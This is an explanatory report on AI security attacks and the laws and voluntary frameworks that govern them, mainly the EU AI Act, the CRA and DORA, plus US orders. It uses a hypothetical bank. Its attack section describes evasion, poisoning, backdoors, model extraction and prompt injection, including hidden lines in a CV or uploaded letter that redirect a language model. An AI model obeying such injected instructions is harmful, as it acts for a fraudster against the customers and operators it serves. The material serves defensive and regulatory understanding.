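# Security rules for machine learning systems: gaps in the law and the voluntary threat frameworks used in their place

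## What it means to attack and to secure a machine learning system

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the examples. The trained model then handles new cases. An AI system is a deployed product or service that contains one or more such models, together with the software, data and tools around them. It has the weak points of any other software, plus others that arise because anyone who can influence the examples, the inputs or the parameters can influence the outputs.

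An AI-specific attack works through a model's data, inputs or parameters rather than through an ordinary software flaw. The field that studies these attacks, adversarial machine learning, is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces some of them to 1988 and counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. In November NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents, AI systems that take actions through tools.

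### Two systems at one bank

A hypothetical European bank runs two AI systems. One is a loan scorer that the bank built itself. It takes the figures in a loan application, such as income, debts and repayment history, and returns a score estimating how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank trained the scorer on the records of past borrowers and retrains it as the outcomes of newer loans become known.

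The other system is a customer assistant. It is built on a large language model that the bank bought from a supplier. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. The assistant answers questions in a chat window and reads documents that customers upload, such as payslips and letters. It can also call an account tool, which is ordinary software that looks up and changes customers' accounts.

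Vassilev and colleagues would class the scorer as predictive AI and the assistant as generative AI. They note that most industrial applications are still predictive, although chatbots get more attention. The bank holds the scorer's training data, code and parameters, and can inspect or rebuild any of them. For the assistant, it controls the instructions, the documents and the account tool, but must rely on the supplier's account of how the model was made. European Union law also treats the two systems differently.

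### Assets, vulnerabilities, threats and controls

Security specialists describe both systems with terms that predate machine learning. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines an asset as any valuable logical or physical resource that an organisation owns. The bank's assets include the scorer's parameters, the borrowers' records and the servers that hold them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a threat exploits a vulnerability to damage an asset. Threats can come from outside the organisation or from inside it, for instance from an employee with access to the training data. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk.

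In the assistant's case, the asset is the money in a customer's account. The vulnerability is that the language model may treat a sentence in an uploaded letter as an instruction. The threat is a fraudster who writes a letter containing such a sentence. One control is a rule that the customer must confirm every payment outside the chat window.

The word "flaw" doesn't fit machine learning well. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a mistake in a particular part of the code that someone can correct. A loan-scoring model can have no programming errors and still give a good score to an applicant who has learned which figures to adjust. The weakness is in the statistical pattern the model learned, which is also what makes the model useful.

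Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes a system useless or slow for everyone, an integrity attack makes it give the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information the owner meant to keep private. They also classify attackers by knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows the model's design and training data, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about either and can only send inputs and look at the outputs, like any customer of the bank.

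### The main classes of attack

**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. An applicant to the bank might rearrange debts on paper so that the scorer rates them as a safer borrower, although their ability to repay has not changed. Researchers have used a few black and white stickers to make image classifiers misread road signs, and have also attacked financial models that work on tables of figures.

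Evasion also happens outside laboratories, often by crude methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study in which Apruzzese and others examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

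**Poisoning** means corrupting training data or a pre-trained component so that the resulting model misbehaves. A loan broker could slip fake repayment records into the bank's files, and after the next retraining the scorer would favour applicants who resemble the broker's clients. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because the attacker needs some influence over the training process. The documented cases mostly involve systems that keep learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. The bank's scorer also learns from new records, so it can be poisoned too, though more slowly. The assistant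 could be poisoned mainly at the supplier, where the bank cannot see it.

**Model extraction** means querying a model many times and using the answers to build a substitute that behaves like it. A fraud ring could submit invented applications to the bank, note the scores and fit its own model to them. An exact copy is impossible, and even a functional equivalent takes too much computation to build in the general case. But Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from several online services, including simple kinds such as logistic regressions and decision trees. Extraction is often a step towards another goal. With a good substitute, for example, the ring could rehearse evasion without the bank noticing.

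**Inference of private training data** means using a model's outputs to learn about the people whose records it was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is possible because a model tends to fit its training examples more closely than new ones. If the bank had trained a model only on customers who fell into arrears, finding that a named person's record was in the training set would reveal that they had fallen into arrears. A related attack estimates a property of the whole training set, such as the share of borrowers from one group.

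**Prompt injection** means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Similarly, a letter uploaded to the bank's assistant could contain a hidden line that tells it to change the account's contact details. The attacker needs no access to the bank's systems, only a customer who uploads the letter.

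### What ordinary security measures can and cannot do

Much of the danger to an AI system is familiar from other software, and familiar measures deal with it. Foundjem and colleagues examined machine learning software repositories and found that the most frequent weaknesses were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, all long known to software engineers. Patching removes such flaws. Access control keeps most people away from the borrowers' records, which is why Vassilev and colleagues recommend it against poisoning. A firewall makes it harder for an outsider to reach the server that holds the scorer's parameters and steal them outright.

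These defences do not stop the applicant who has adjusted the figures. The firewall and access control let the application through because an authorised person sent it using the proper form. A patch would not help, because the attack does not depend on a faulty line of code. The bank can limit how many queries one user may send, which slows extraction and the trial and error behind evasion. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round such limits, and recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

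Defences designed for machine learning offer more protection, but they have drawbacks. In adversarial training, developers add manipulated examples with the correct answers to the training data, so that the model learns to resist them. The resulting model is usually less accurate on unmanipulated inputs and costs more to train. Other methods can certify that no change below a certain size will alter an output, but they cover only some inputs or work only on smaller models. Published defences also have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 of them using attacks designed for each one.

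Differential privacy is a firmer defence against inference of training data. It puts a mathematical bound on how much anyone can learn about a single record from a model's outputs. A tighter bound generally makes the model less accurate, and organisations often settle for a loose bound. Differential privacy protects the borrowers' records but not the model, so it offers no guarantee against model extraction.

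Prompt injection shows the limits of patching most clearly, because it resembles a problem that software engineers did solve. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written application runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database never treats the user's text as a command. David C argues that a language model can't be protected in the same way, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight. Filtering for suspicious phrases does little, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

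*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The paper's theorem is that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests, can hold against every possible prompt. It applies to systems that take prompts, such as the assistant, but not to the loan scorer. It also gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so it leaves open how much effort a successful attack would take. For a bank deciding what to do next year, that effort matters more than the fact that some prompt would work. When NIST announced the result in June 2026, it said defenders should keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim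 is to make an attack take more resources than attackers have.

Limiting the damage from an attack on the assistant largely means restricting the account tool. David C recommends that when a language model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While the assistant reads a letter from a stranger, it should have no more power over the account than the stranger has. Ordinary software has to enforce this, because a model that an attacker has misled cannot be relied on to follow the rule. The bank should also log the assistant's tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones can reveal the attack. If the bank cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

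Security staff therefore have to manage these weaknesses throughout a system's life. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev says that attacks are more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

### Four kinds of text about security

A bank can find a great deal of written advice on securing its machine learning systems, and some of it is law. The texts often cover the same attacks in similar words, but they differ in who wrote them and in what happens to a bank that ignores them.

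| Kind of text | Who writes it | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Legislators, and authorities to which they give the power | The EU's AI Act | An authority or a court can impose a sanction |
| Formal standard | Committees of a recognised standards body | ETSI TS 104 223, a European specification of baseline security requirements for AI | No sanction in itself, but the bank may lose a legal or commercial advantage that depends on following it |
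| Official guidance | Government agencies | NIST's taxonomy of attacks; the NCSC's advice on prompt injection | No sanction in itself |
| Community threat framework | Non-profit organisations, with companies and volunteers | MITRE ATLAS; the OWASP list of risks for language model applications | No sanction in itself |

Formal standards are not law, though they are easily mistaken for it because they are worded as requirements. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, cannot fine anyone, and a company may disregard its specifications unless a law or contract requires it to follow them. The European Union gives special standing to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding law. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that it meets the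 legal requirement.

Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their NIST document is voluntary and lacks the force of law, although a government's name on official guidance can make it look more binding than it is. They add that the document does not establish a legal defence either, so a bank could not answer a claim merely by pointing out that it had followed NIST.

A community threat framework is a public, structured catalogue of attacks, often with countermeasures. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of methods attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers rank the most serious software risks. Prompt injection is first on its list for language model applications. Neither body has any authority over the bank, but official advice still draws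 on their catalogues. David C cites the OWASP ranking and arranges the NCSC's recommendations to match the ETSI specification.

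## What European Union law requires, of which systems and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that deals most directly with AI-specific attacks. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Its two security duties are in Article 15, for high-risk AI systems, and Article 55(1)(d), for the most capable general-purpose models. A system that is not high-risk has no security duty of its own under the Act, even if an attack on it could do serious damage. Other EU laws impose general security duties on products and companies, whether or not their software contains a model.

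### High-risk systems and Article 15

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, law enforcement, biometric identification and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to check the product.

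The duty falls on the provider. Article 3 of the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting into service includes a company's own use, so a company that builds a system for itself is both a provider and a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. A company that buys a finished high-risk system is only a deployer, and its main duties are to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.

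Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its fifth paragraph deals with attackers. A high-risk system must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The paragraph then turns to weaknesses specific to AI. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the provision, gives the full list of what the provider's measures must address "where appropriate":

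- data poisoning, through the training data
- model poisoning, through pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The Act's list of attacks names poisoning and evasion. Model extraction and the inference of private training data presumably count as confidentiality attacks, a term the Act does not define. The list does not mention prompt injection. A hidden instruction could count as an input designed to make the model err, although the model may be correctly following the instructions it was given. The Act's general sentence about third parties is a safer basis for covering prompt injection, since someone who injects instructions is plainly trying to change the system's outputs. That sentence fits an outside fraudster better than an employee who tampers with training data, but the list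 of attacks is not limited to outsiders.

Article 15 also separates errors and faults, which paragraph 4 treats under robustness, from attacks, which paragraph 5 treats under cybersecurity. Machine learning researchers often do not make this distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's outputs to both adversarial and non-adversarial causes, the latter often being differences between new data and the model's training data. The two kinds of cause can look identical. For example, one loan applicant may merge two debts because it is cheaper, while another does so because a broker has learned that the scoring model rewards it.

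The article requires measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but sets no threshold or test for this. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the detail. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the defences before the system goes into use.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, and a breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The authority for AI systems that banks use in their financial services is normally the national financial supervisor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave some cases to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office alone now supervises systems in very large online platforms and search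 engines, and most systems built by the same company or group as their general-purpose model. Financial supervisors still oversee systems that financial institutions provide for their regulated services. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### The largest general-purpose models and Article 55

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. These models can perform many different tasks and are among the most capable available. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations.

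This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The 2026 amendments did not postpone it. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the duty through the AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the duty in more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include at least outsiders not working for a state and the company's own insiders. The signatory then adopts measures to meet the goal, including encrypting stored parameters, restricting access to them, checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and hiring outsiders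 to review the defences.

These measures mainly protect a model against theft and unauthorised access. The code covers jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) in a separate safety commitment. A supplier could therefore protect its model's parameters well and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in a customer's letter.

The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. According to Recital 41 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A provider may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. A provider that has not signed must show by other means that its protection is adequate.

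### The postponement of July 2026

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Digital Policy Alert records that the European Parliament passed the regulation by 423 votes to 57.

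The European Union's stated reason, in recital 2, is that the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Commission's original proposal. The duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or twelve months after for Annex I products. The dates now in the law would have been only the latest possible start dates.

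Two telecommunications associations wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, while CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for fixed dates. The legislators chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But the duty will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, and providers would then have to comply without them, which the postponement was supposed to prevent.

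Niestadt also reports that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. This estimate covers compliance costs but not what attacks might cost during the extra sixteen months.

The main objection is that, under Article 111(2), the rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 applies this to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the start date may keep selling identical units after it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

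The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later start date extends it to more systems. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported criticism of the provision during the negotiations. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of recruitment software marketed before December 2027, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it gave companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

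The exemption spares companies from having to rebuild or withdraw products that were lawful when they sold them. Its practical effect depends on how often providers redesign their systems, and commercial software rarely stays the same for long. The drawback for security is that attackers can keep studying an old model and improving their methods, while its provider has no duty under Article 15 to keep up. The exemption may even discourage providers from thoroughly redesigning a system to resist a new attack, because the redesign could bring the whole system under the Act.

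Article 15 may also stop applying to Annex I products in other ways. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit Article 15 in those cases. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Soares that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could delay the standards in those sectors and weaken regulation.

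### When general product security counts as compliance

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, in 2024. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Some of these products are also high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, such as a recruitment program that an employer installs on its own computers. The CRA spares the manufacturer from having to prove the program's security separately under each law.

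Article 12 of the CRA avoids this. A high-risk system within the scope of the CRA counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

1. The product meets the essential requirements in Part I of the CRA's first annex, for example on known exploitable vulnerabilities and unauthorised access.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements in Part II.
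3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act refers to these conditions and has the same effect. According to recital 19 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it was meant to make the existing rule more visible without changing the relationship between the two laws. Digital Policy Alert reports that the provision applies from 2 August 2026. It has had little practical use so far because neither Article 15 nor the CRA's product requirements apply yet.

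On paper, this route secures protection against AI-specific attacks. Besides meeting the general requirements, a manufacturer must satisfy the third condition, which requires the level of protection in Article 15, including protection against the attacks it lists. Under Recital 51 of the CRA, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

In practice the guarantee is weaker. The essential requirements are general and do not mention training data or model parameters. The reference to poisoning is in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. The third condition refers back to Article 15, which again requires whatever is appropriate. The manufacturer writes the declaration, and in most Annex III cases no outside body has to check it first. A careless manufacturer could describe its encryption and update process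 at length but say little about testing its model against poisoning and evasion, and the omission might come to light only if an authority investigated.

Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and the European Union defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Susceptibility to prompt injection seems to fit this definition, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Read literally, the requirement would bar the sale of almost any product that lets a language model read untrusted text.

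The Commission's guidance of July 2026 suggests a more practical reading. It accepts that manufacturers cannot remove all risk, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. They must still address the remaining risk well enough to satisfy the law, whatever their own tolerance for risk or their costs. If the available measures are not enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For a language model, that could mean removing its ability to make payments.

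The guidance is not binding, and the Commission may later issue more on how the CRA relates to the AI Act. Manufacturers also have no harmonised standard to follow yet. None had been cited in the Official Journal by 27 July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), published by the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

Article 42(3) covers only the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the manufacturer must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness. It also applies only to systems within the CRA's scope, which excludes many AI systems. According to Orrick, software is normally in scope only if users receive it to run themselves, for instance as a download. Software that runs remotely is usually outside the scope, unless the manufacturer is responsible for the remote processing and the product could not perform one of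 its functions without it.

### What NIS2 and DORA add

NIS2 and DORA regulate organisations rather than products. Member states apply NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, through national laws that require organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. The directive covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, so it can apply to a company that offers an AI model as an online service.

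For banks, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting. It has applied since 17 January 2025. PayTechLaw's *Cyber Resilience Act* summarises its requirements as robust management of technology risks, continuous monitoring and strict control of outsourcing. DORA also requires banks to test their systems, in some cases through simulated attacks.

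DORA does not list AI-specific attacks, but it covers a bank's information systems generally, including those that contain models. It applies to old and new systems, whether or not their AI is high-risk. Its weakness is that a bank could write a thorough risk assessment about servers, passwords and backups without asking whether someone could poison its training data. The bank's own staff or its supervisor would have to notice the omission. The General Data Protection Regulation separately requires the bank to secure personal data, including the records of past borrowers.

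### How the rules apply to the bank

The bank's loan scorer evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals, an Annex III use. The bank built the scorer for its own use, so the bank is both provider and deployer. Article 15 would cover the broker's fake repayment records as data poisoning, the applicant's rearranged debts as evasion and, most likely, the fraud ring's copying of the model as a confidentiality attack.

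But the scorer is already in service. Under Article 111(2), it will stay outside Article 15 after 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether retraining counts. The AI Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Osborne Clarke's text defines as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The bank's scorer has never had such an assessment. Retraining the same model on newer loans looks like normal operation, while switching to a different kind of model or adding new data sources looks more like a new design. A cautious bank would prepare for the 2027 date anyway, since it will probably want to replace the scorer eventually.

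The CRA shortcut is unlikely to help with the scorer, because the scorer runs on the bank's own servers and customers do not download it. The bank might argue otherwise if its mobile app offered instant loan decisions and needed the scorer to make them.

The customer assistant is not high-risk as long as it only answers questions and carries out account requests. Article 15 therefore does not apply to it, even though it can change customers' accounts and prompt injection is a serious threat. The assistant would become high-risk, and Article 15 would apply, if the bank let it read payslips to judge whether a customer should get a loan. If the underlying model counts as one with systemic risk, Article 55(1)(d) binds the model's supplier but not the bank.

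The CRA may apply to the assistant if customers use it through the bank's mobile app. Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance includes a section on classifying banking apps as products. AFME, a financial industry body, accepts in its *Guidance on the interplay between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act* that mobile banking apps are covered, but asks the Commission to confirm that they are the only such product in the sector. Under recitals 11 and 12, the CRA also covers a service that the bank develops and the app needs, but not a cloud service developed outside the bank's responsibility. The assistant's own software and the account tool would therefore probably be covered, and a model running on the supplier's servers probably would not. If the bank offered the assistant only on its website, the CRA would normally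 not apply.

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) already apply to an app within its scope. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, a more detailed notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than two weeks after the fix. The definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include a successful prompt injection. AFME argues that a bank which already manages vulnerabilities and patches as DORA requires should not have to prove this again under the CRA.

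| Duty | Loan scorer | Customer assistant | Applies from | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, but the present version only after a significant design change | No, unless the bank uses it for a high-risk purpose such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 | Financial supervisor |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | No | Binds the supplier if the model has systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
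| CRA, reporting | Probably not | Probably, if it is part of the mobile app | 11 September 2026 | Market surveillance authority |
| CRA, product requirements | Probably not | Probably, if it is part of the mobile app | 11 December 2027, for new or substantially modified versions | Market surveillance authority |
| NIS2 | No, DORA applies instead | May bind the supplier as a cloud provider | Date of the national law | National cybersecurity authority |
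| DORA | Yes | Yes, including the outsourcing of the model | 17 January 2025 | Financial supervisor |

The bank's contract with the supplier matters more for the assistant than it appears from the table. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement on information, technical access and other help between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The assistant is not high-risk, so the bank cannot rely on this article for it. Suppliers of general-purpose models must give some documentation to companies that build on them, and DORA requires certain security terms in contracts with technology suppliers. If the bank wants the supplier to test the model against prompt injection and share the results, it will probably have to negotiate those terms itself.

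## What the United States, the United Kingdom and China require

None of these three countries has a law like Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires protection against poisoning, evasion and other attacks on models. In the United States, the president has given orders to federal agencies, two states have passed laws covering developers of the largest models, and the consumer protection authority has opened an inquiry under general law. The United Kingdom has detailed but voluntary advice on AI security, and binding rules for essential services. China regulates generative AI more closely than either country, though most of its rules concern the text that models produce.

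### Executive Order 14409

An executive order from the US president binds federal agencies but cannot by itself create duties for private companies. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the developer Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) mentions reports that the administration had considered mandatory reviews of such models and dropped the idea. Trump had postponed a signing expected on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

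Section 2 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with federal computers and critical infrastructure. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

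Section 3 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites reports that earlier drafts had a 90-day period.

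Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute.

The order deals mostly with attacks carried out with AI and very little with attacks on AI. The classified test measures how well a model can hack, which has little to do with how easily someone could poison or hijack it. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize criminals who use AI to break into computers. The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, which would cover a model's parameters, but none of its tasks deals with that directly.

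A memorandum that Trump signed three days later, NSPM-11, comes closer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it requires the AI systems that national security bodies adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also directs officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The memorandum does not cover civilian agencies or private users such as banks.

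### What became of the deadlines

On 10 June, ahead of its deadline, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to rank vulnerabilities by risk and fix the worst ones quickly. The ranking depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and the 180-day transition period ends in early December 2026.

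The directive does not apply to federal contractors. But *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems.

No patch exists for prompt injection, so an agency could meet every patching deadline and still run a chatbot that is exposed to it.

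The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The White House had not settled how companies would join or how Gold Eagle would protect the sensitive information they sent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog on financial regulation. The blog also predicts that US banking supervisors may eventually mention Gold Eagle in their guidance on managing vulnerabilities.

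In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It also warned that a central store of model details and threat data could attract attackers.

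The voluntary framework for new models was due on 1 August. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported in August that it was ready, but the White House had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The large companies had read it, but open-source developers had largely been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers who have not seen the framework cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot check whether it includes any test of a model's own defences.

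### How voluntary the reviews are

Critics of the order disagree about whether it is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay away, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Two advocacy groups told Roll Call that Congress should make the reviews mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley said the same, and his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run the reviews.

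The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by contrast, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which temporarily removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The wider launch followed in July, after the administration reportedly approved it. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the government was meanwhile pressing Meta to join the reviews.

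Adam Conner, who also wrote the October piece on the unpublished framework, wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration. The events themselves are strong evidence that a developer of a very capable model can't safely ignore a federal request. They are weaker evidence of a licensing system, because a licence normally has published conditions and an appeals procedure. The government acted because of what the models could do to other people's computers, so a company whose model was easy to attack but poor at hacking would have had no reason to expect the same treatment.

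### The change of name in federal documents

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. Anyone looking for US rules after September 2026 therefore has to search for both terms.

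President Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence" does not change what any security rule covers. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes a simple loan-scoring program. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The order does not change the wording of statutes either, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

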